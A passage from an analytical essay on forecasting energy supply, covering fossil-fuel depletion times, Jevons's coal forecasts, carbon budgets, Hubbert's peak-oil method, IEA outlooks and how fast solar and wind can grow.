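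The formula also gives the rate of use when the fuel runs out, which is P + rS. For the BGR's full total at 2% growth, that is about 12,100 EJ a year, or 23 times today's use. Use would not fall from that rate to zero within a year, so production would stop growing long before the fuel ran out. The expiry time is therefore best read as an upper limit on how long growth could last.

The totals also assume that the fuels can replace one another. If use of each fuel grew by 2% a year, the oil in the BGR's estimate would last 68 years, the gas 92 and the coal 207. The combined stock would therefore last as long as the totals imply only if people made liquid fuels and chemicals from coal, or used electricity from coal to run things that now run on oil. Both are possible, but making liquids from coal wastes much of its energy, which would shorten the life of the stock.

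### Six hundred years of American coal

Claims like the one that annoyed Bartlett still appear. *Interior Releases Major Update on Coal Potential Beneath Federal Lands*, a July 2026 press release from the US Department of the Interior, counts 4.2 billion short tons (0.907 tonnes each) of coal reserves at active mines and another 356 billion of "available" resources. It says this could supply the whole country for "at least 600 years at the current rate of consumption".

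American coal use has mostly fallen since 2007, so constant use isn't an absurd assumption for the United States alone. But a forecaster who wants coal to support growth can't use the 600-year figure, because coal that would last 600 years at constant use would last 128 years if use grew 2% a year.

A bigger problem is that nearly all of this coal is not in reserves. USGS's *Assessing U.S. Coal Resources and Reserves*, a 2017 fact sheet from the US Geological Survey, explains how geologists get from one to the other, using the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana:

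| Stage | Billion short tons | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Original coal | 1,156 | 100% |
| Left after past mining and natural losses | 1,148 | 99% |
| Available after geological, environmental and social restrictions | 179 | 15% |
| Recoverable after removing coal too deep or thin to mine | 162 | 14% |
| Reserves, where the coal would sell for more than it costs to mine | 25 | 2% |

Only 25 billion of the 179 billion available tons were worth mining. If the same share applied to the 356 billion tons in the press release, about 50 billion would join the 4.2 billion already in reserves. The coal would then last about 90 years instead of 600, or a little over 50 with 2% growth. This correction is rough because the share varies with location and the price of coal, but counting coal that nobody can sell at a profit is still the much larger of the two mistakes.

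Dividing reported reserves by current production can underestimate how long a fuel will last. USGS's *Coal beneath Federal lands in the United States* (2026) reports that the 34 mines on federal land produced 261 million short tons in 2024. Their reported reserves would last 16 years at that pace. That doesn't mean federal coal will run out in 2040, because mining companies prove new reserves as they use up the old ones.

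Official labels can obscure the difference between identified and recoverable coal. In *U.S. Coal Reserves* (2025), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives a "demonstrated reserve base" of 468 billion short tons for the whole country. This figure counts identified coal, and the EIA considers only about 249 billion tons of it recoverable.

### Jevons's test case

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons did the same calculation for Britain, early enough that his projection can be compared with what happened. Britain mined 83.6 million tons of coal in 1861, and Jevons took its use to be growing by 3.5% a year. He projected that at this rate Britain would use 2,607 million tons in 1961, and slightly more than 100 billion tons in total over 110 years.

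The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had about 83 billion tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface, which was much deeper than any mine at the time. This would have lasted about a thousand years at the 1861 level of use. Jevons concluded that growth at the rate of his time would exhaust it in somewhat more than a century, and the expiry-time formula agrees, giving 102 years.

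Jevons used the figure of 2,607 million tons of coal to show that growth had to stop, writing that "our present happy progressive condition is a thing of limited duration". He said Britain could never reach such amounts, though writers sometimes quote the number as a failed forecast. He expected the slowdown to become noticeable within a century, as deeper mines made coal more expensive, and thought costs might damage British industry within a lifetime.

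British coal output peaked in 1913 at about 287 million tons, only 48 years after *The Coal Question* was published. Output had grown by an average of 2.4% a year since 1861. If it had grown by 3.5% a year, it would have reached 500 million tons by 1913. In 1961, Britain mined about 190 million tons, a fourteenth of the figure for that year in Jevons's table.

Jevons was right that growth would end within a century, long before the coal did. He was also right that British industry would lose ground to countries with cheaper coal. American output overtook Britain's around 1900. He observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal by making it worth using in more places, an effect now called the Jevons paradox.

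Jevons was wrong about substitutes. He considered wind, water, timber and petroleum and dismissed them all. He thought petroleum was only the "essence of coal", scarcer than coal itself, and that using more of it would only drain the coalfields faster. He didn't foresee the oilfields of the twentieth century, natural gas or nuclear power. He also expected rising costs from deeper mines to end the growth of British coal, but they were only part of the cause. British coal lost many of its export customers because of the First World War, and from then on ships, railways and homes moved to other fuels. When Britain's last deep coal mine closed in 2015, most of Hull's 83 billion tons were still underground.

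Britain in 1913 could import oil because other countries had plenty of fuel, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import from. The example is therefore less reassuring than optimists about substitution sometimes think, although it does suggest that production of a fuel can stop growing because something better becomes available. The important question is then how fast the alternatives can grow.

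### The carbon limit

Jevons worried that Britain would run short of coal. The world now has more fossil fuel than it can safely burn, and the limit set by the climate is probably much lower than the limit set by geology.

Burning fossil fuel releases CO2 in proportion to the fuel's carbon. *Depletion of fossil fuel reserves and projections of CO2 concentration* (2022) calculates that each kilogram of methane in natural gas produces 2.75 kilograms of CO2. Real fuels are mixtures, so the paper estimates its conversion factors from consumption and emissions between 1980 and 2020. In the BGR's figures for reserves, coal, which makes up the largest share of the stock, releases the most CO2 per unit of energy on average, at about 96 million tonnes per exajoule. Oil releases about 83 million and gas about 56 million. The oil average combines conventional crude, at about 73 million, with oil sand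 and extra-heavy oil, at about 107 million.

A carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit while keeping a given chance of limiting warming to a given level. In late 2025, the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated that the budget from the start of 2026 was 1,055 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C. For 1.5°C, it was 170 billion tonnes, or about four years of current emissions.

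Burning the fossil fuel reserves estimated by the BGR would release 3,298 billion tonnes of CO2, over three times the 2°C budget. The oil and gas reserves alone would exceed the budget. Burning all the reserves and resources would release about 53,000 billion tonnes, fifty times the budget. The central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is that each thousand billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C of warming. Burning the reserves alone would therefore add about 1.5°C to the roughly 1.4°C of warming so far.

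Bartlett's formula also works for a carbon budget, with the budget as the stock. People emit about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, including emissions from clearing land. The 2°C budget would last 25 years at that rate, or about 20 if emissions grew by 2% a year. At the same growth rate, the reserves counted by the BGR would last 46 years and its full total 158.

Welsby and colleagues, in a 2021 paper in *Nature*, modelled the cheapest way to supply the world's energy with an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. They found that nearly 60% of the world's oil and gas reserves and 90% of its coal would have to remain unextracted in 2050, and that oil and gas production would need to fall by about 3% a year until then. The German Bundestag's research service gives the paper's figures for unextracted reserves in Europe as 72% of oil, 40% of gas and 90% of coal. The carbon budget left for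 1.5°C has shrunk a lot since 2021, so the same calculation would now leave more in the ground.

Coal output ends when a mine is empty, but it can continue after a carbon budget is used up, and the damage gets worse. The same German survey cites the IPCC's judgement that the world will more likely than not exceed 1.5°C even if it cuts emissions sharply. It also cites German government advisers who found that the country had already used up its share of the 1.5°C budget. World coal use set a record in 2025. Forecasts of what people will do should treat the carbon limit as a matter of probability and should not assume a fall in fossil fuel use just because the budget requires one.

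Forecasters who assume decades of growth in fossil fuels should also state how much warming they assume. Capturing CO2 from power stations and factories is the main way to keep burning these fuels with less warming. If the world burned all its present reserves, it would have to capture and bury about two-thirds of the CO2 to stay within the carbon budget for 2°C. It currently captures around 50 million tonnes a year, or a little over a thousandth of what fossil fuels emit.

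## Estimating when fossil production stops growing

The expiry time assumes that production can keep rising until the last tonne is extracted. No oilfield works that way, because oil flows into a well under pressure, and the pressure drops as the field empties. Fiévet, Forró and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK*, examined the two countries' fields one by one and found that production in most of them rose quickly, peaked or plateaued, then declined over a long period.

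A country's output grows only if new fields add more production than old ones lose. If existing fields lose 5% a year, 2% growth requires new production equal to 7% of the total every year, and that amount doubles every 35 years. Companies also tend to develop the biggest and cheapest fields first. Growth ends when new fields no longer cover the losses, which can happen with half or more of the oil still underground.

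### Hubbert's method

In 1956 the American geologist M. King Hubbert turned this idea into a way to estimate when production would peak. According to *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023), he began with the axioms that production of a finite fuel starts and ends at zero, and that the area under the production curve equals the ultimately recoverable resource. Anyone who knows that total and the production so far can sketch the rest of the curve. Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand and only later used the logistic curve.

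Let Q be all the fuel extracted so far, U the ultimately recoverable resource and r the growth rate at the very start. Annual production P is the rate at which Q grows, and on a logistic curve it follows a differential equation:

P = dQ/dt = r × Q × (1 − Q/U)

While Q is tiny compared with U, the bracket is close to 1 and extraction grows exponentially. As Q rises, the bracket shrinks towards zero. *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources* (Mercure and Salas, 2012) describes a justification that others worked out later. Explorers find oil more easily near fields they already know, which accounts for the Q, and they find less as less remains undiscovered, which accounts for the bracket. This argument is about discovery, though, and production follows discovery only loosely.

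The right-hand side is largest when Q is half of U, so production peaks at rU/4 a year when half the fuel is gone. Production grows at a rate of r × (1 − 2Q/U) a year. This rate falls from the start and has halved by the time a quarter of the fuel is gone, so the assumption of constant percentage growth fails well before the peak.

The remaining parameter to estimate is U. Hubbert based his value on geologists' estimates of how much oil the country would eventually yield, but U can also be estimated from the production record. Dividing the equation by Q gives P/Q = r − (r/U) × Q, so plotting P/Q against Q gives a straight line. *Peak Nothing* (Rustad, 2011) explains that this line is flat for exponential growth and slopes downwards for logistic growth, reaching zero where Q equals U.

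Suppose a country will eventually produce 200 billion barrels and its r is 6%:

| Extracted so far (billion barrels) | Annual production (billion barrels) | P/Q | Growth of production | Years from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.08 | 5.4% | 4.8% | −37 |
| 40 | 1.92 | 4.8% | 3.6% | −23 |
| 80 | 2.88 | 3.6% | 1.2% | −7 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.0% | 0% | 0 |
| 150 | 2.25 | 1.5% | −3.0% | +18 |

A forecaster who has only the figures for 40 and 80 billion barrels sees P/Q fall by 1.2 percentage points over 40 billion barrels. At that rate, P/Q falls from 3.6% to zero after another 120 billion, which gives the right total of 200 billion and a peak seven years away. If the last reading had been 3.8% instead of 3.6%, the same method would have given a total of 232 billion barrels and a peak eleven years away. The method also needs data that already show a slowdown. Fiévet and colleagues point out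 that before one appears, a wide range of totals fits the data equally well.

### American oil

Hubbert's best estimate of total recoverable oil in the United States was 150 billion barrels, which put the peak in production in 1965. He knew that earlier estimates had been too low, so he also drew a curve for 200 billion, a figure Deming thinks he regarded as an outer limit. The extra 50 billion barrels delayed the peak by only five years, to 1970.

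US output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and then fell for 38 years, to 1.8 billion in 2008. The US National Academy of Sciences called Hubbert's theory a "mathematical proof". But horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which had opened up shale gas, also worked for oil. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018, when it reached 4.0 billion barrels, and was about 5 billion in 2025. By the end of 2021 Americans had extracted 239 billion barrels, well above Hubbert's upper figure, and production showed no sign of ending.

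Hubbert's higher estimate of the total recoverable oil, U, gave the right date for the peak, but the total was too low and the long decline towards zero that he predicted was wrong. He treated U as a fixed quantity that geologists could estimate, and his estimates left out oil in rock too tight for the wells of his day. In 1957 Richard Gonzalez objected that better techniques and new discoveries would make 150–200 billion barrels look conservative, and he cited an Interior Department figure of 300 billion.

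Hubbert's own paper mentioned Illinois, where oil production had peaked once before seismic surveying, which started there in 1937, led to a second peak about four times higher. Despite this warning, he used a single curve for the whole country, one that resembled Ohio's history more than Illinois's. Ohio's output later exceeded its 1890s peak as well, in 2019. Hubbert had also written that production could pass through "one or more maxima", which Deming takes as an admission that no single curve could predict anything.

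Deming's conclusion that Hubbert was wrong and his critics were right seems fair about how much oil there was, but less fair about growth. US oil output grew by an average of only 0.5% a year between 1970 and 2019, and it was below its 1970 record for 47 of those years. A forecast made in 1970 that assumed output would keep climbing would have been wrong for decades, even though the oil was there.

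### A peak that held

British oil output, nearly all of it from the North Sea, peaked in 1999 at about 2.9 million barrels a day and is now under a quarter of that. The price of oil rose about fivefold between 1999 and 2008, which gave companies a strong reason to pump more, but they couldn't, and output fell by almost half.

Even here a forecaster could have identified the peak too early. British output reached an earlier high in the mid-1980s, fell by more than a quarter by 1991 and then climbed to its true peak. Norway's output peaked around 2001 and has levelled off at roughly 60% of its maximum, largely because of Johan Sverdrup, a giant field discovered only in 2010.

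Fiévet and colleagues forecast the decline by fitting a decay curve to each field, checking it against data they had held back, and adding an estimate of future discoveries. The fields that had each produced over 50 million barrels followed a logistic curve of discovery, and companies had found most of them. The number of small fields still to come was much harder to pin down. Their forecasts of remaining oil to 2030 were 45% higher for Norway and 66% higher for Britain than the standard method gave. (The totals in barrels can't be right as printed, since Norway pumps the paper's 188 million barrels in under four months, so only the comparison is usable.)

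Small fields explain why the decline has lasted. The paper estimates that fields below about 10 million barrels are unprofitable at $100 a barrel. Companies invested $380 million in one Norwegian field, Gaupe, which held about 1.2 million barrels, worth some $120 million. There may be many fields like it under the North Sea, but they make almost no difference to output. American shale was different because each well cost far less than an offshore field and companies could drill thousands in the same rock.

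### How often the curve bends back up

Rustad tested whether minerals typically behave like North Sea oil or like American oil by making the P/Q plot for world production of seventeen raw materials. Many had once followed a downward line towards a finite total, but most of those had since returned to exponential or faster growth. Someone making the plot for bismuth or phosphorus in 1990, for cobalt or platinum in 1995, or for manganese in 2000 would have concluded that the world had already extracted nearly all it ever would. The plots for lithium, helium and the rare earths never pointed to a finite total.

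The trend line for world oil also shifted. From about 1970 to the early 1980s, the plot implied total production of 700–900 billion barrels, and after that about 2,000 billion. The earlier period includes the two oil shocks, when high prices cut consumption, so the lower estimate probably reflected politics as well as geology. The later line also put the peak too early. If the total is 2,000 billion barrels, production should peak once 1,000 billion have been produced. The world passed that point around 2005, but oil supply set a record in 2025.

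Rustad doesn't think his result is necessarily good news, because a resource can grow exponentially and still be finite. But the result makes the estimate of U less reliable. A straight line on the plot describes the deposits and methods in use at the time, and it can't be used to predict when a new method will arrive.

Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, makes the best case for forecasting production with logistic curves. He separated US oil production into fracking and ordinary wells, and found that a logistic curve fits about a century of output from ordinary wells extremely well, with its midpoint in June 1976, give or take three months. That midpoint is six years after the actual peak, partly because Alaskan oil arrived in 1977. He then fitted a second logistic curve to fracking alone, using data up to 2018, and forecast that total US output would fall to 2.9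 billion barrels in 2025 and 1.3 billion in 2030. Actual output in 2025 was about 70% higher than his forecast.

The old and new curves fitted their data equally well, but the old one described wells that companies had been drilling for a century, while the new one described a technology that was ten years old and still improving. Logistic curves are useful for a mature region with stable methods, but they are close to useless for dating the peak of a new region.

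### What prices do

Mercure and Salas describe the stock as a distribution of fuel over extraction cost, from cheap desert oil to expensive oil in sand or deep water, rather than as a single total. At any given price, companies can profitably extract part of this fuel. When the cheap fuel runs low, the price rises and more of the expensive fuel becomes worth extracting.

Activity in the Canadian oil sands surged when oil passed roughly $85–95 a barrel in early 2007, stopped when the price dropped below that in 2008, and resumed when it recovered in 2009. A Hubbert curve doesn't include price, so it can't reproduce these swings. Mercure and Salas also reject the main alternative in economics, Harold Hotelling's 1931 rule, under which owners extract a resource so that its price rises in line with the interest rate. Companies would need perfect foresight and full knowledge of every deposit to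 follow this rule, and there is no clear evidence that they follow it.

Rising prices also reduce demand. Drivers buy smaller cars, factories waste less heat, and over a longer period people replace the fuel altogether. Replacement is slow because power stations last for decades, so a price rise can burden consumers for years before consumption falls much.

Mercure and Salas use their model to explore how far future supplies and prices could go. They describe their simplest runs, which keep demand fixed whatever the price and allow no new technology, as limiting cases of extreme resource use. When they connect the model to one of investment in power stations, substitution lets the system avoid the price rises. The simplest runs therefore indicate how much could be supplied, but they do not forecast when use will start to fall. The model also leaves out wars and other political interruptions.

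### Peak supply and peak demand

Fossil fuel production can peak because producers can't profitably extract the additional fuel buyers want (a peak in supply) or because buyers want less even though producers could extract more (a peak in demand). The two look the same on a graph of production. Pennsylvania's output of anthracite, a hard coal, followed a symmetric Hubbert curve almost perfectly, yet much of the coal is still in the ground. Deming cites the geologist Peter McCabe's explanation that customers had switched to other fuels.

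Price is usually the best way to tell whether fossil fuel output is falling because of limited supply or weak demand. Rising prices, as in Britain after 1999, suggest a limit on supply, while flat or falling prices suggest a lack of customers. A supply limit can also reduce demand, since high prices drive people to alternatives that they keep when the price comes down.

Long-run forecasts of total energy need to distinguish a peak in fossil fuel supply from a peak in demand. A peak in supply leaves the economy short of energy unless another source fills the gap, whereas demand peaks because another source has already filled it or people have found a way to need less. Deming scorns the idea of peak oil, but he still expects world oil production to peak eventually as nuclear power gradually replaces oil.

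### The Hormuz crisis

The price test cannot distinguish a geological peak from a wartime disruption, because supply falls and prices rise in both cases, as they did in 2026. Before the Iran war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, a fifth of world supply. By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil output and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*.

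The 2.8 billion barrels is only about 0.15% of the world's oil reserves, and nearly all of it is still in the ground. The IEA's demand forecasts changed with the political situation. World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026) reported that in June, when a reopening seemed close, the agency expected world consumption to fall by 1.1 million barrels a day in 2026. By August it expected a fall of 1.6 million. Forecasters who fit a curve to world oil output should probably leave 2026 out, or at least check how much it affects the result.

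A cut caused by politics can still end growth for good. World oil use never got back to its pre-1973 growth rate, although the embargo lasted only months. In November the IEA examined a scenario in which the risks to shipping persist. The world's need for oil through the Strait of Hormuz would then fall to 8.5 million barrels a day in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). The Middle East would still be the largest exporter of oil.

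### What the current outlooks project

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, is the most widely used set of projections. Its scenarios are conditional on policy, and the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said that none of them is a forecast. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, Carbon Brief's article of 4 December on the outlook, sets out the main ones:

- The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in law or in force.
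- The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force.
- The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario works backwards from limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100.

These changed little from the year before, despite the crisis. The larger change is in a new Additional Response Case, in which governments respond to the crisis by speeding up electrification and cutting fuel imports. In that case, electric vehicles alone would displace over 11 million barrels of oil a day by 2035.

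The table compares projections of oil demand. The last column gives the average change per year since 2024, when demand was about 100 million barrels a day by the IEA's count. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, puts it slightly higher.

| Projection | Oil demand (million barrels a day) | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| IEA 2026, Additional Response Case | 97 in 2035, 85 in 2050 | −0.6% to 2050 |
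| IEA 2026, Stated Policies | 101 in 2035 | +0.1% |
| IEA 2025, Current Policies | 113 in 2050 | +0.5% |
| OPEC 2025 | 123 in 2050 | +0.7% |

Even OPEC, which has an obvious interest in high numbers, projects growth at half the 1.4% a year of recent total energy supply.

Under the 2025 Stated Policies scenario, coal was at or near its peak, and oil would peak around 2030 and gas by 2035 (Evans and Nam 2025, *IEA*). The 2025 Current Policies scenario instead had oil and gas growing until 2050, and total energy demand rising by 90 EJ, or 15%, by 2035, according to DieselNet. That is about 1.3% a year, so under this scenario forecasts can still assume steady growth for the next decade.

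Other outlooks differ more by region than in total. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), a comparison of several organisations' scenarios by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, finds that demand for all three fossil fuels generally falls in the Americas, Europe and the former Soviet countries. In Africa, Asia and the Middle East, coal demand also falls, but oil and gas demand grows in many of the scenarios. A forecast that world demand will peak soon therefore depends mostly on what happens in Asia.

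Sceptics think the IEA has been too quick to see peaks. In *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, published by the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank, Atkinson, Sieminski and Mills (2026) argue that for several years the IEA based its scenarios on aspirations and promises that increasingly differed from what was happening. They welcomed the 2025 outlook, which brought back the Current Policies scenario. The IEA's record gives them some support. The agency suggested in its 2018 outlook that coal use might have peaked, but coal use set a new record in 2025. In 2023 its data pointed to a possible peak in CO2 emissions that year, but in its 2026 outlook it says they may have peaked in 2025.

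The predicted peak in fossil fuel use keeps slipping by a year or two, and the sceptics are probably right that it will come later than the Stated Policies Scenario projects. But growth has already slowed from its old rate, to about 0.9% in 2025.

### All fossil fuels together

We can also apply Hubbert's method to fossil fuels as a whole, using the stocks from the previous section. People have burned roughly 24,000 EJ, judging by cumulative CO2 emissions of about 1,800 billion tonnes, so U is that amount plus the remaining stock. We can then calculate r from today's use of 518 EJ a year.

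| Fuel still to come | Expiry time at 2% growth | Logistic peak | Production at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGR reserves, 38,918 EJ | 46 years | in 14 years (about 2039) | 550 EJ a year |
| BGR oil and gas, low coal estimate, 97,000 EJ | 78 years | in 52 years (about 2077) | 810 EJ a year |
| BGR reserves and resources, 580,642 EJ | 158 years | in 142 years (about 2167) | 3,400 EJ a year |

With the smallest stock, growth ends about thirty years before the expiry time, and use never rises more than 6% above today's level. With the largest, use peaks only about sixteen years before the expiry time, because nearly all the fuel would still be left when consumption became very large. The first row is too pessimistic because it assumes that no resource will ever become a reserve. Hubbert made a milder version of the same mistake. The last row requires the world to burn nearly seven times as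 much fossil fuel as it does now, mostly coal, which would exceed any carbon budget.

Last year's growth of 0.9% is close to the 0.8% a year that the first row implies for today. The match doesn't show that the first row is right, because solar power, efficiency and mild weather also slow the growth of fossil fuel use, and one year is too short to establish a trend.

Modis fitted a logistic curve to world energy consumption since 1860 and divided the result between the fuels according to trends in their market shares, without using any estimate of the fossil fuel stock. His forecast implies fossil fuel use of 519 EJ in 2025, almost exactly what the world used. But his forecast for renewables other than hydropower was about a fifth of what wind and solar alone supplied on the same accounting. He forecasts fossil fuel use of about 580 EJ in 2050, which would mean growth of only 0.4% a year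 from now on.

Most of this evidence suggests that fossil fuel use will level off around 2030–2050, at no more than about a tenth above today's level, mainly because demand weakens. It could go higher mainly if Asia keeps adding coal and gas, both of which are plentiful. Once fossil fuel use levels off, any growth in total energy supply has to come from other sources. If total supply keeps growing by 1.4% a year, it will reach about 850 EJ in 2050. With fossil fuels constant at 518 EJ, other sources would have to grow from 83 EJ to about 330 EJ, a fourfold rise in 25 years, or 5.6% a year.

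## Estimating how fast other sources can take over

To keep total supply growing by 1.4% a year once fossil fuels level off, other sources would have to grow by 5.6% a year until 2050. Oil use grew faster than that between 1950 and 1973, rising about sixfold, or nearly 8% a year. But that added only about 4 EJ a year, while non-fossil sources would have to add 10 EJ a year for 25 years. Whether they can do that depends on how a new energy source's growth changes as the source gets large.

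### Past transitions

Vaclav Smil, a scientist who has written many books on the history of energy, measures the length of a transition from the year a source reaches 5% of world supply. The table gives his dates for coal, oil and gas reaching that level. The total supply used here includes firewood, so today's shares are lower than the Energy Institute's.

| Source | Reached 5% | Reached 25% | Highest share | Share in 2025 |
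|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 1840 | about 1875 | about 55%, around 1910 | 25% |
| Oil | about 1915 | about 1955 | over 40%, in the 1970s | 31% |
| Natural gas | about 1930 | not yet | 23%, now | 23% |
| Nuclear | mid-1980s | never | about 6%, around 2000 | 5% |
| Wind and solar | not yet | not yet | 3%, now | 3% |

Coal took about sixty years to go from 5% of world energy to half. England had switched from wood to coal earlier, in the 1600s. Oil rose about as fast as coal at first but never reached half, and gas has risen more slowly than either. Nuclear power grew by about 20% a year between 1970 and 1986, but by only 1.5% a year since then.

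In *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, published in Scientific American, Smil used this record to argue that hopes of a quick switch are wishful thinking. He recalled that Amory Lovins had claimed in 1976 that small renewable sources would supply 33% of America's energy by 2000. Renewables of every size supplied about 6% that year. In 2008 Al Gore said the whole US electricity supply could be repowered within a decade, but ten years later non-fossil sources supplied only a little over a third of it.

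Others have found similar timescales. The economist Roger Fouquet studied fourteen transitions in British heating, power, transport and lighting. Going from the first innovation to dominance took more than a century on average, and the spread of the new source alone took nearly fifty years. Arnulf Grubler, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, estimated that the world's shift to coal and steam took roughly 130 years and the later shift to oil, gas and electricity about 80. An article on the website Resilience reports that ways of generating electricity took an average of 43 years to go from discovery to widespread adoption.

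Much of that time is spent in an early stage, when a technology is expensive and often fails. Solar cells date from 1954, so solar power has already been through this stage. Fouquet's fifty-year figure is therefore a better guide than his hundred-year figure for a forecast made now.

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz thinks the word "transition" is a mistake. In his 2024 book *More and More and More*, he argues that new fuels were added to old ones and often increased the demand for them. British coal mines in the early 1900s used more timber to hold up their tunnels than the whole country burned as fuel in the 1750s. The world burns more wood today than in 1900, and more coal than ever.

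Fressoz is right that, in world totals, new energy sources have added to old ones, which is why supply could grow for two centuries while each fuel's share rose and fell. According to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), oil met 61% of the growth in supply between 1966 and 1975, coal contributed the most between 1996 and 2005, and gas and renewables each met about a third between 2016 and 2025. But the pattern may be changing in electricity. Evans and Nam report that low-carbon sources met all the growth in demand in 2025, while fossil generation stayed flat. If new sources start to replace old ones, total supply will grow more slowly than it did when they only added to them.

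### Fast countries

Some countries have moved much faster than the world as a whole. After the 1973 oil shock, the French government ordered reactors in large batches, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from 8% in 1974 to about 75% in 1990. The Netherlands found a giant gas field at Groningen in 1959 and got about half its energy from gas by 1971. In Pakistan, according to Ember, solar power rose from 3% to 22% of electricity in four years, and the government cancelled shipments of liquefied gas as a result.

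These cases show that people can replace power stations and heating systems quickly when the alternative is ready and they have a strong reason to switch. They are weaker evidence of how fast the whole world can switch. Pakistan could import so many Chinese panels because its orders were small compared with what Chinese factories could make, but the world as a whole has no outside supplier. The French programme changed only the electricity supply, and French cars kept burning oil.

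### The 1% rule

In 2009, Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell published two rules of thumb in *Nature* about how energy technologies grow. First, a new technology grows exponentially for a few decades until it supplies around 1% of world energy. In the twentieth century, this growth was about tenfold per decade, or 26% a year. Second, growth then becomes roughly linear, and the technology settles at some share of the market.

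Kramer and Haigh's explanation is that industry avoids building too many factories and is reluctant to scrap equipment that still works. Suppose a technology will eventually need 3,000 gigawatts (GW) of equipment that lasts 30 years. Once all of it is in place, the industry will sell 100 GW of replacements a year. If the industry builds 100 GW a year from the start, capacity grows in a straight line for 30 years, and the factories then stay busy making replacements. If it instead grows by 26% a year until it finishes, it builds about 620 GW in the last year and then loses five-sixths of its orders. Investors who see this coming stop adding factories well before the end.

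Wind and solar have now passed 1% of energy supply, so they can serve as a test. The date they passed it depends on whether their output is counted as its fossil-fuel equivalent (the substitution method) or as electricity alone.

| | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Reached 1% of world supply, counting fossil equivalent | about 2013 | about 2019 |
| Reached 1%, counting electricity only | about 2020 | about 2023 |
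| Share of world supply in 2025, electricity only | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Growth in 2025 | 8.2% | 30% |
| Electricity added in 2025 | about 200 TWh | about 600 TWh |

Wind fits the rule well. It has added about 170 to 260 TWh every year since 2020, with no upward trend, so its percentage growth has halved since 2021.

Solar doesn't yet fit this pattern. Its output has grown by about 26% a year since 2019, the same rate that Kramer and Haigh gave for technologies still below 1%. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports that solar output rose by 600 TWh in 2025, the largest one-year rise ever for any source, excluding rebounds from economic shocks. Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016) replied to Smil that the forces that held back earlier fuels wouldn't restrain solar. Solar output has risen more than eightfold since then.

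Installations have started to level off, though. PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026* puts new solar capacity at 664 GW in 2025, up 12% from 2024, after a 32% rise the year before. For 2026, the IEA expects 547 GW, down from its own count of 634 GW for 2025, and BloombergNEF expects 556 GW (Øvrebø, 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). For 2030, they expect 632 and 658 GW respectively. The IEA's total for 2026–2031 averages about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If that is right, solar is entering linear growth two or three years after reaching 1% on the Energy Institute's count.

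The slowdown may not be permanent. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, also expects solar installations to fall in 2026, to 612 GW, but denies that the slowdown is structural. In pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), it attributes the fall to a 24% drop in China and expects growth of 18% in the rest of Asia-Pacific and 48% in the Middle East and Africa. The IEA has also been wrong about solar many times, always by guessing too low. One bad year in one country is weak evidence for a law of growth, and installations would have to stay flat for several more years to establish one.

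### From 10 EJ to 600 EJ

Solar panels supplied about 10 EJ in 2025. If their output grew 30% a year, it would reach 600 EJ, as much as all energy sources together supply now, in about 16 years (ln(60) ÷ ln(1.3)). At 10% growth, it would take about 43 years. If the world instead kept installing 600 GW a year, adding about 2.3 EJ of electricity to annual supply each year, it would take more than 250 years.

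| Solar supply | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 | Reaches 600 EJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 37 EJ | 138 EJ | 7,100 EJ | about 2041 |
| 10% a year | 16 EJ | 26 EJ | 108 EJ | about 2068 |
| 600 GW a year | 22 EJ | 33 EJ | about 65 EJ | after 2250 |

The 10% row starts below the linear one because 10% growth would add only 1 EJ next year. That takes about 265 GW of panels, less than half of what companies already install each year. Assuming constant installations therefore gives more energy than assuming 10% growth until the early 2040s, and much less after that.

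The 30% row is impossible, and the first limit is the size of the electricity market. The world generated about 115 EJ of electricity in 2025, and solar growing at 30% would match that before 2035. After that, solar could grow only as fast as people replaced engines, boilers and furnaces with electric ones.

Extrapolating past growth has overestimated how fast solar would expand. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) includes an extrapolation from 1983–2013, when solar energy grew by 42.5% a year. At that rate, solar would have supplied about 10% of the world's energy in 2025 and 20% in 2027. Its actual share in 2025 was about 4% on the same accounting. The extrapolation was only an illustration, and solar did grow very fast, but a growth rate that was too high by less than 15 percentage points made the projected share about two and a half times too large in just over a decade.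 *A short review and discussion about the limiting factors* (Kratzenberg, Zürn and Rüther, 2021) listed ten things that could turn the exponential growth of wind and solar into linear growth. It argued that if governments and companies dealt with these, the world could almost eliminate CO2 from energy by 2030. Fossil fuels still supplied 86% of energy in 2025.

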